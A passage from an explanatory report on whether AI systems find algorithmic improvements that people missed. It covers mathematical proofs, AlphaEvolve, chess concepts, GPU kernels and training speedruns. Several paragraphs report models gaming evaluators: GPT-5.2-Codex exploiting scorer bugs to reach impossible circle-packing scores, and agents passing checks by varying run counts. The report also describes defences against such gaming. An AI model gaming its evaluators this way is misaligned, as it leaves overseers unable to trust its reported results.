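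Only a few of the problems that people had left open were easy for this machine. It solved two of 68, about 3 per cent, and Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, including the money spent on failures. That is cheap for a result that would merit a paper in a leading journal, but the machine had to try many problems for an occasional success, and a person had to pick out the problems first.

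The share rose quickly, and by 29 October 2026 Epoch AI's web page for the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 as solved. Many of the new solutions came from a much larger set of results that OpenAI released that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They cover 372 groups of results in fields such as geometry, algebra and computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group corresponds to about one problem, the model succeeded on around 9 per cent of them. OpenAI estimated that an average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

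Some of the claims would be extraordinary if they held up. One is reportedly a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can do better than the approximate methods we already have, provided a widely held assumption in computer science is true. An AGI could use such a proof to rule out some searches for better algorithms, but the proof would not itself make any program faster.

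Mathematicians have checked only part of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had proofs in Lean. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some of the others may contain errors.

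Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement means what it should.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. Others complained about the writing. A mathematician in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Michael Douglas of Harvard told reporters that the release began a new era for mathematics.

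It is also unclear how many of these problems people had tried to solve. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anybody at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had generated those questions itself. If so, people hadn't missed the answers, because the questions were new. That doesn't apply to the problems on Bloom's list, which he had published before the release.

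### Size and checking

The table sets the finds side by side, beginning with those that make a program faster or improve a numerical record.

| Find | How long people had worked on it | Size of the gain | Automatic evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio equaliser, 2026 | under 10 years | 3.6 times as fast | Yes, simulated signals |
| Sorting routines, 2023 | decades | up to 70% faster on short lists, 1.7% on long ones | Yes, tests and timing |
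| 4 by 4 matrices in binary arithmetic, 2022 | 53 years | 4% fewer multiplications | Yes, exact check |
| 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers, 2025 | 56 years | 2% fewer multiplications | Yes, exact check |
| Matrix multiplication exponent, 2026 | 57 years | 0.2% at a million rows, in theory | Yes, exact check |
| Spheres in 11 dimensions, 2025 | decades | one more sphere in 592 | Yes, exact check |
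| Sign function, 1987 | little direct effort | a few instructions | Yes, test numbers |
| Tone detector, 1996 | no comparable design | fewer than 40 cells, on one chip | Yes, measured output |
| Robbins problem, 1996 | 63 years | question settled | Yes, rules of algebra |
| Erdős's problem about sums, 2026 | 95 years | question settled | Yes, Lean |
| OpenAI's manuscripts, 2026 | varies | 372 groups of claimed results | Lean for about 42% |

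Among the programs, the gain is smallest where people had worked longest. The machines found an improvement of a few per cent in a widely used method that people had worked on for half a century, and a factor of 3.6 in a field less than ten years old. Eleven cases are too few to establish a rule, but this is roughly what we would expect if decades of work leave only small improvements to find. The theorems don't follow this pattern, because a proof settles a question completely however long people have worked on it.

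Nearly every find had an automatic evaluator, partly because AlphaEvolve and similar systems can't start until someone gives them a way to score their attempts. We therefore can't tell from these finds whether machines would be equally good at finding improvements that are hard to score, such as a training method that helps only large networks. OpenAI's manuscripts come closest to testing what happens without an automatic evaluator. People still have to check the proofs for more than half of the main results, and a mathematician may need months to review an argument that the model produced in a few hours.

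## Whether those finds came from a different way of thinking or from more search

A machine may find something people had missed because it thinks differently, because it tried far more candidates than people could, or because nobody had looked hard. The second explanation depends on the machine's speed and on running many copies of it. The third doesn't depend on any advantage of the machine, since a person with a free month might have found the same thing.

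Each explanation leads us to expect something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Difference | The machine succeeds in a few attempts where experts have tried hard, and people and simple programs can't match it afterwards |
| Volume | A simple program matches the find if it makes enough attempts, and the machine fails if it can make only a few |
| Neglect | People match or beat the find soon after it draws their attention to the problem |

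We can't tell from any of these observations whether the machine thinks differently from humans or has greater general ability, because an exceptionally good mathematician would also succeed quickly where others had failed. To distinguish the two, we have to look at what the machine finds hard as well as what it finds easy.

### People and simple programs that caught up

In binary arithmetic, AlphaTensor cut the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 5 by 5 matrices from 98 to 96. In October 2022, soon after DeepMind's announcement, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) got it down to 95 in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$*. They started with AlphaTensor's method and applied a series of transformations until one multiplication became unnecessary.

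That result depended on AlphaTensor's, but Kauers and Moosbauer's result for 4 by 4 matrices didn't. They started from the ordinary method, which uses 64 multiplications, and the same technique took them down to 47. Their method matches AlphaTensor's record but isn't equivalent to AlphaTensor's method. So a search can get from 64 to 47 without a neural network trained on the problem, which favours more search or past neglect of the problem over a different way of thinking as the explanation. Unlike earlier searchers, though, Kauers and Moosbauer knew that 47 was possible, so they knew it was worth continuing below 49.

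AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers met a similar response. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) gives a straightforward C++ version that ran faster in two online timings. Excluding the test's own running time, AlphaDev's routine took about 6 per cent longer with one compiler and 24 per cent longer with another. Newer versions of the compilers turn the C++ program into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's 17, so AlphaDev's routine was slower despite being shorter. Each timing was a single run, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. But a programmer could have written this version years earlier, and probably nobody had bothered because the old routine was good enough.

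Programming contests show how much better people do with more time. The Japanese company AtCoder runs contests in which entrants write the best program they can for a problem with no known perfect solution. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) ran four search systems, all using the model Claude Opus 5, on five past contests. The table shows how the systems would have ranked in one contest, AHC015.

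| Search system | Rank among the original entrants | Rank including later submissions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 15th | 130th |
| EvoX | 4th | 93rd |
| CORAL | 4th | 57th |
| AgentDiscover | 1st | 5th |

A system that would have come fourth in the contest drops to 93rd once people have had more time, perhaps partly because they could study the winning programs. The best system, AgentDiscover, held up better. It would have won all five contests, and with later submissions included it still came first in two, third in two and fifth in one. The model may have read people's solutions during training, since the contests were over. Beating the people who tried can mean much less than it seems to when those people had little time.

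### What the evolved changes are

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every step of 121 runs by four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, because a final program doesn't show how the system reached it. The runs lasted 100 rounds each, used five language models and covered 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from AtCoder contests. A language model then sorted every change to a program into nine types, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of people who checked a sample of 200.

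The most common type of change was adjusting a number, such as a step size or the number of repetitions, but other types were more likely to help. The odds of raising the score were about 3.6 times as high for changes that brought in outside code as for other changes, and about 1.6 times as high for changes to the program's overall structure. The first figure is less certain because the model's classifications differed most from the human checkers' for that type. If it is right, calling on software that people had already written was one of the most useful things these systems did.

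Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the final score came from adjusting numbers. They took programs from the middle of the runs, left their structure alone, and tuned the numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. They allowed only 24 tries per program. Of 15 tuned programs that they compared with the best one from the whole run, 13 matched or beat it. In one run on a geometry problem, the system had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning a program from the middle of that run brought it to 0.886.

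In mathematics, an ordinary tuning program could have made most of the later rounds' improvements. This is strong evidence that those gains didn't come from a different way of thinking. It doesn't rule out a different way of thinking in the earlier rounds, because the language model had written the structure that the tuning program then improved. The runs were also short and mostly used cheap models, so they aren't enough to determine how AlphaEvolve reached 48 multiplications.

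When a run reached a new best score, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically reached about three-quarters of the original score. The breakthroughs were therefore partly repeatable and partly luck, and a system that makes many attempts will get lucky more often.

### How much the search contributes

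AlphaEvolve and its imitators run a language model inside a search scaffold, software that decides which earlier programs the model sees and which it should try to improve. If the finds came from the volume of search, then either a cleverly organised search should matter a great deal, or a very simple one should do as well with enough attempts.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared a sophisticated scaffold called ShinkaEvolve with two simple procedures on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. The first procedure asks a model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, showing the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the previous round. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The first procedure matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems,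 and the second did so on six.

Sampling in rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. But on the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, both simple procedures got only 438 and ShinkaEvolve got 402. The models tended to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending one that mathematicians already knew. AlphaEvolve's better result may have come from more attempts, its scaffold or expert advice, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

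The few hundred programs produced for $20 tried many more than a few hundred possible solutions, because many of the programs are themselves searches. For example, a language model writes a program that tries thousands of arrangements of circles, and the evaluator scores only the best one.

On one problem, a person's idea improved the result more than any of the searches had. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple procedures had all lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple procedures reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large as the earlier one. Existing systems rely on people to state the problem, so they can't make this kind of change themselves.

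Experts can also pass on ideas through the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes hints about where to put the larger circles and which mathematical software to use. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three when Gideoni and colleagues removed the hints.

A larger test of scaffolds had a similar result. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried 30 scaffolds on three mathematical problems with four models, generating more than 3.1 million responses. They compared each scaffold with the simple rule of always asking the model to improve the best program so far. None was reliably better across the models and problems. One that chose a random earlier program a fifth of the time looked promising, but with 30 scaffolds, some were bound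 to look good by chance. The full version of OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, came last.

The same experiment provides good evidence that more search does not fully explain the finds, because the larger models had fewer attempts. The table gives each model's average score, in per cent, when it used the simple rule and kept the best of five runs.

| Model | Programs per run | Circle packing | Heilbronn triangles | Autocorrelation inequality |
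|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 1,600 | 78.4 | 24.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 1,600 | 93.6 | 56.1 | 96.1 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 320 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 96.6 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 160 | 97.6 | 89.8 | 94.3 |

The triangle problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. The smallest model had ten times as many attempts at it as the largest model and scored about a quarter as much. The most effective strategy Gupta and colleagues tried, switching between scaffolds during the search, raised the smallest model's score only to about 36. On this problem, the quality of each attempt mattered far more than the number of attempts. Quality mattered much less on the autocorrelation problem, where all four models scored about the same.

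Spending longer on each attempt can also work better than making more attempts. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compared two systems that used the same model and the same budget of 40 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each system had to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible.

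OpenEvolve wrote 1,510 programs and reached 2.541. Vesper, built by the researchers who ran the comparison, wrote only 452 but used more than three times as many tokens on each. It reached 2.636, slightly above both AlphaEvolve's result and the best human result. The comparison covered only one task, with two runs per system. Vesper's agents could also run and debug their programs before submitting them, while OpenEvolve's model couldn't, so longer thought may not explain the whole difference.

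These results make it unlikely that the number of attempts alone explains what language models find, since better models need fewer attempts. But we would also expect this if better models were simply more capable and didn't think in an unusual way.

### Chess ideas that people did not have

The best evidence for a different way of thinking comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its advantage over people could come from calculating more moves, from reasoning in new ways about familiar ideas, or from knowing things that people don't.

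To look for such knowledge, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network. Their method had four steps:

1. Take a position and compare the line of play AlphaZero prefers with lines it considered and rejected.
2. Find a simple pattern in the network's internal numbers that is stronger along the preferred line. This pattern stands for a possible concept.
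3. Keep the concept only if another AI system improves faster at such positions after seeing examples of it.
4. Keep it only if it contains information that is present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones.

In one example, AlphaZero moves its queen to the back row and starts shifting its pieces to the other side of the board, although most strong players would keep attacking the enemy king. The plan is slow and eases the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps the advantage.

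Schut and colleagues then gave positions like this to four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, and showed them AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, the grandmasters were better at finding AlphaZero's moves in other positions with the same concepts. Four players is a very small sample, and the test measured agreement with AlphaZero. But the grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood the plans and had not just memorised moves.

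People have studied chess intensively for centuries, so neglect is a poor explanation for why they missed what AlphaZero found. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn strong habits about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero made its own connections between ideas and positions. If they are right, AlphaZero benefited from lacking these human habits.

Volume still played a part, since AlphaZero developed its judgement by playing far more games than any person could. But once it had learned, the concepts were part of how it assessed a position. A copy slowed to human pace would still have them, so for the claim about easy gains, they count as a different way of thinking.

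Either side can cite the fact that the grandmasters could learn the concepts. It suggests that people could always have understood these ideas and only needed someone to point them out. But nobody had found them. The claim is about what each searcher finds easily, not what each could understand once shown, so a difference in habit is enough to make it true.

If people can learn a machine's ideas from a few examples, AI researchers can learn from weaker systems long before there is an AGI. This also supports the argument that the easy gains would already be taken. But we can't tell how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because the method excluded every concept that another AI system couldn't learn from examples, which would include any that only AlphaZero could use.

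### How unlike people language models are

Even AlphaZero has a lot in common with human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from its network after training, although nothing in the training rewarded playing like a person. Apparently, some ideas are so useful that any good player will discover them. In the model of a hundred improvements, this makes it unlikely that a machine's ranking of the improvements by difficulty would be completely unrelated to ours, even if it learns without human examples.

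Language models should think even more like people, because they learn from what people have written, including the standard algorithms and the usual ways of tackling a problem. This fits the finding that expert hints in the prompt make such a difference, and the complaint that two of OpenAI's most exciting mathematical results relied on ideas from recent papers. They may often find things by combining human ideas that no single person had put together. That could give them a real advantage over any individual researcher, but mostly because they have read more.

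GPT-6 Astra's results on Erdős's conjectures are harder to explain without some difference in how it thinks. It reliably solved two problems that mathematicians had left open but could not solve most of the others. If its successes had come from more search alone, we would expect a few lucky ones spread over many problems. Mathematicians may still have just neglected those two problems, since we don't know how many hours they had spent on them.

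Greater general ability could also explain the finds, but Astra's successes don't look like those of a person who is simply better at everything. GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, whereas a mathematician who could reliably prove conjectures that had defeated experts would not usually need help with a training program. This is fairly good evidence that the order of tasks from easiest to hardest differs between AI and people. But it also counts against the claim about easy gains, because the AI is strong at proofs and weak at the kind of work that improving its own algorithms would require.

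Models sometimes find flaws in programs that people wrote. In the circle-packing experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wrote programs that exploited mistakes in the evaluator instead of packing circles better. Some scored more than 10 billion on a problem where the best valid score is about 2.636. When a second model checked for such exploits, it rejected between 8 and 17 per cent of the stronger model's programs and none of those by a smaller, cheaper model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also found loopholes in several evaluators from earlier research. On one task, their system scored 0.926 with the original evaluator and 0.795 after they closed the loophole.

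These flaws are the closest thing in the experiments to what a code modality would reveal, because they were errors in ordinary code that the programmers had overlooked. But more search is enough to explain why they were found, since hundreds of attempts at a high score are a good way to stumble on a loophole, and researchers probably hadn't checked the evaluators very carefully.

### Long chains of inference in present systems

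Present systems lose track during long chains of reasoning, which Yudkowsky expected machines not to do. In the 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, about 30 per cent of the lines a system added to a program were exact copies of lines it had deleted. The gap between deleting a line and restoring it was usually only five rounds. In all but three runs, this repetition became more common over time.

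The successful chains of changes were also short. In mathematics, the best program at the end of a run was typically six changes away from the starting program, and in the AtCoder contests it was four. Most of the other changes were dead ends. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, six steps succeed about 94 per cent of the time, so a careful person could manage a chain of that length. A single change may involve a lot of reasoning, but none of these runs depended on getting hundreds of changes right in a row.

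Starting afresh seems to help, whereas we would expect a mind that benefited from ever longer chains of reasoning to do better by continuing. AgentDiscover lets a language model run its own search for hours, deciding what to look up, test and submit. As the record of its earlier reasoning grows, the model tends to stick to old ideas and becomes more likely to forget the task. When it gets stuck, it writes down what it has learned and ends the session. A new session then starts with an empty memory and access to the notes. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that after more than five attempts without progress, restarting this way made improvements both more likely and larger.

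People work in much the same way when they write down a result and come back to it the next day. With this arrangement, AgentDiscover did better than systems with fixed scaffolds. On a task set by Anthropic to make a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible, it reached 960 cycles, while the best of the other systems reached 1,098 with the same model. Most of these results come from single runs, so the smaller differences between systems may be due to chance.

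The longest reliable chains of reasoning that machines now produce are probably proofs in Lean. A model can make many mistakes and still finish with a correct proof, because Lean's checker rejects each faulty step. The reliability comes from the checker, which a patient person could also use. No such checker exists for reasoning about how a new training method will affect a large network, so an early mistake may go unnoticed until someone pays for the training run.

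## What AI systems have gained in their own code and training

AI companies already use AI systems to speed up the software that trains and runs their models. None of these systems is an AGI, but this is the kind of work where an AGI would find easy gains if the claim is right. The published results cover small models and full-scale commercial ones.

### A faster kernel for Gemini

AlphaEvolve, the agent that found the 48-multiplication method, runs on Google's Gemini language models and has also sped up Gemini's training. That training multiplies very large matrices, so a kernel cuts them into tiles and multiplies the tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the details of the compiler. AlphaEvolve wrote better rules for choosing the tile size than Google's engineers had.

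According to *AlphaEvolve*, the 2025 paper that introduced the system, the new rules made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Google measured both figures itself. AlphaEvolve searched for the rules using half of the matrix shapes Google had collected from the kernel's users, and Google tested the rules on the other half. The search took days, while engineers had needed months for similar work.

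Amdahl's law explains why making the kernel 23 per cent faster cut training time by only 1 per cent. The law applies to speeding up any part of a job, as well as to adding processors. The less time the part takes up, the less speeding it up shortens the whole job. Google's two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5.3 per cent of training time. The table shows how much training time faster versions of the kernel would save.

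| Speed of the kernel | Cut in total training time |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast (AlphaEvolve) | 1.0% |
| 2 times as fast | 2.7% |
| 10 times as fast | 4.8% |
| Takes no time at all | 5.3% |

An AGI could therefore save only another 4.3 per cent or so by perfecting this kernel. To double the speed of training, it would have to improve many parts of the process or find a method that needed much less training.

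AlphaEvolve also improved the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a formula for choosing a machine. If a job would take a fraction *c* of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is:

```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
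```

The job goes to the machine with the highest score. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. Google found that the formula recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity on average, and Google DeepMind (2025) said it had been in use for over a year. Google's data centres do a lot besides AI, so only part of that saving goes to training or running models. The formula is simple enough that an engineer could have found it.

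The result closest to Yudkowsky's idea of a code modality came when AlphaEvolve edited code that people hardly ever edit. The code was an attention kernel, the routine a transformer uses to compare each piece of text with the others, which a compiler had translated into a form meant for debugging. The compiler had already optimised this code heavily, but AlphaEvolve made the kernel 32 per cent faster and the steps before and after it 15 per cent faster. Human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. The gains apply to one configuration of one model, and Google didn't report how much they saved overall.

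In another test, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. A standard design tool that engineers use later in the process independently found the same improvement, so Google would have had it anyway. The claim about easy gains doesn't cover chips, but this case is a small example of how existing methods can leave fewer easy gains for an AI to add.

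### Kernels that experts had tuned for months

Attention kernels are a harder test, because engineers have put so much work into them. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, gave a coding agent seven days to write one for NVIDIA's B200 chip. They compared its kernel with cuDNN, NVIDIA's library, and FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source version. Experts had spent months writing each of these for this generation of chips. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, explored more than 500 ideas without human help and produced 40 successive versions.

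When each piece of text was processed using only earlier pieces, as in most language models, the agent's kernel was 0.4 to 3.5 per cent faster than cuDNN and 5 to 10.5 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4. Without that restriction, it was about 2 per cent faster than cuDNN on long texts, and the difference on short texts was too small to measure. NVIDIA's researchers did all the timing. If this step took a fifth of a model's training time, a 3.5 per cent speed-up would cut total training time by about 0.7 per cent.

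On GatedDeltaNet, a less common alternative to ordinary attention, the same system's code ran up to 4.1 times as fast as the existing code. This fits the pattern in other algorithms that machines have found, where gains are small if people have already worked hard on a program and much larger if they haven't.

The size of a speed-up also depends on what it is measured against. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that writes kernels. Its code ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. But its kernels were only about as good as those that experts wrote by hand, so an expert with enough time could have made most of the 17-fold gain too. The main benefit to Meta was that each kernel took hours to develop instead of weeks, which is an advantage of speed rather than of a different way of thinking.

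People also do much of the work in projects of this kind. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a kernel-writing contest entry that used agents to search for faster code. People set the goal, built the tests, wrote optimisation guides and collected examples of good kernels. They also switched between GPT and Claude models when progress stalled.

### Training a small model faster

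A faster kernel runs the same training in less time, while a better training method changes what the network learns from each step. The best public record of improvements to training methods comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), which is tiny by current standards.

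In April, METR (2026) reviewed the competition's first 77 records, which 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. METR judged that a factor of 21 came from fairly shallow ideas, such as changing a setting or adopting a new software library. The deeper ideas included Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, which developers have since used to train much larger models.

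Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but it found typical recent human records similar. One of the agents noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting called window_size, a bug that people had missed for months. A code modality should reveal this kind of mistake, although an ordinary programmer could also have found it by checking whether the setting had any effect.

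Agents have improved quickly at this work. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave them the code for each of 19 earlier records and tested whether they could reproduce the next improvement. They struggled even with a detailed description of the improvement.

By March 2026 an agent could make useful improvements without being told what they were. In his "autoresearch" project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let one run for two days on the code for training a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied the changes to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

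One of the agent's finds was an oversight in code that skilled researchers had been tuning for months. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, one part of the network had no regularisation, a standard way to stop a network's parameters from fitting the training data too closely. People had missed the omission, but the remedy was already well known. Only about one in 35 of the agent's experiments produced a useful change, a rate that was workable because each experiment was so short.

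### New ideas and better experiments

The company Prime Intellect has run the largest public tests of whether agents can find better training methods. It used a version of the speedrun in which contestants may change only how the network's parameters start out and how training adjusts them. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target, so lower is better.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a test in which two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, worked for two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs, and Claude Code cut the number of training steps to 2,930, 2 per cent fewer than the human record of 2,990. Both agents mainly combined and tuned methods that people had published, including some published during the test. In one stage, the agents had to use new ideas, and neither got any to work.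 Prime Intellect's staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent on from a method.

In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* repeated the test with 18 models and no internet access. Each model started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. By then, the leading human entry needed only 2,600. The table gives the best result for five of the models.

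| Model | Steps needed | Fewer steps than at the start | Share of the gap to the human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 17% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 11% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 2% | 8% |

Prime Intellect gave promising runs more time, and Fable 5's best run lasted nearly nine days. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led in comparisons at equal hours or equal numbers of experiments.

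Almost all the models found the same successful ideas, which resembled methods already in the research literature. The best models stood out by running better experiments. They repeated tests with unclear results, removed changes that had stopped helping and went back to rejected ideas after changing something else. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Good human researchers do the same things, so this looks more like greater skill than a different way of thinking.

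In the same test, some models tried to replace experiments with theory. Kimi K3 built a simulation of one calculation inside Muon and adjusted it until the calculation was almost perfectly accurate. But when it trained a real network with the new version, the result was slightly worse than before. Other models' attempts had similarly disappointing results. The simulations helped the models understand what they were changing, but they couldn't replace the training runs.

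### When people become the better investment

Even when an AI agent finds a real improvement, paying a person to find it might have cost less. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better investment only below that budget.

METR interviewed two leading contributors to the speedrun and estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, costing roughly $2,500, to make training 1 per cent faster. It then ran six agents on the March 2026 record. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. At METR's estimated price, $3,000 of human work would make training about 1.2 per cent faster. METR says that this price is very uncertain and that its agents probably ran more experiments than they needed.

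METR compares the work to picking apples to explain why agents do well at first and then fall behind people. An agent can reach only some of the apples, and once it has quickly picked those, it has little left to do. Running the same agent again therefore doesn't double the gain. In this model, an agent's results relative to people's depend on how much other agents have already searched, but not on how much people have.

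This is close to the model of a hundred improvements, except that the machine has its own list. If METR is right, thinking differently does help machines find improvements, but each list is short, and earlier machines make the improvements that later ones could have found. More capable agents can find improvements that less capable ones can't, though, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 suggests that this ability has been growing quickly.

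### False speed-ups

Some reported gains aren't real. The simplest cause is noise, because two runs of the same program rarely take the same time. An agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest will seem to make progress even if none of the changes has any effect. If the timings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, the best of 100 changes that have no effect will look about 1.25 per cent faster on average.

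Two of METR's agents, using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR timed their final programs again. The gains from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were real but smaller than they first seemed.

Prime Intellect guarded against noise by requiring eight training runs for each new record. Their average result had to beat the target by a margin that a useless change would clear only about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect also fixed the random starting points and the number of runs, because agents in earlier tests had passed by varying the number of runs.

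A speed-up is the ratio of the old program's running time to the new one's, so an error in timing either program has the same effect, as *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) points out. Suppose the old kernel takes 20 milliseconds and the new one takes 10, a twofold speed-up. If somebody timed the old kernel while the chip was busy and recorded 25 milliseconds, the new one would appear to be 2.5 times as fast.

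A kernel that runs faster on its own may not speed up a whole model. *FastKernels* (2026) therefore tests AI-written kernels separately and then runs the successful ones together. It compares them with the expert-written kernels that companies use, a much stricter standard than ordinary PyTorch code.

The most misleading speed-ups come from flaws in the evaluator, like those that let GPT-5.2-Codex score more than 10 billion at packing circles. A kernel could seem extremely fast because it returned a saved answer instead of doing the calculation. An AI that appears to have found an easy improvement to a program may therefore have only found a flaw in the test.

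### Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up

The largest figure comes from Anthropic, which gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and has it make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

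Because the task stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the models have become much better at optimising code. But it doesn't mean that an AI could make frontier training 52 times as fast, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

If the whole 52-fold gain had come from making better use of the same processor, the original code would have been using less than 2 per cent of the processor's capacity. A company whose training already used 40 per cent of its chips' capacity could gain at most a factor of 2.5 in this way. Some of the gain may have come from doing less arithmetic, but frontier developers have also spent years removing unnecessary arithmetic.

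The comparison with people is limited too, because Anthropic doesn't say how much faster a person could make the code in a month. People can also achieve large speedups when a program starts out slow. The NanoGPT contributors, for example, sped up their code by a factor of 31 in less than two years.

Anthropic has also found that a result from a small experiment may not carry over to a large model. It asked agents to find a way for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent after a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

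Claude's work on ordinary software at Anthropic is a better example of an AI handling more than a person can keep in mind. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to remember so much unfamiliar code at once. The fixes made the software more reliable but did not improve Claude's own abilities, and much of Claude's advantage was speed.

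Amdahl's law applies to Anthropic's engineering work as well as to its programs. Its engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Reviewing the code has become a new bottleneck. Anthropic now uses Claude for part of the reviewing, and estimates that Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

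### Research without a score

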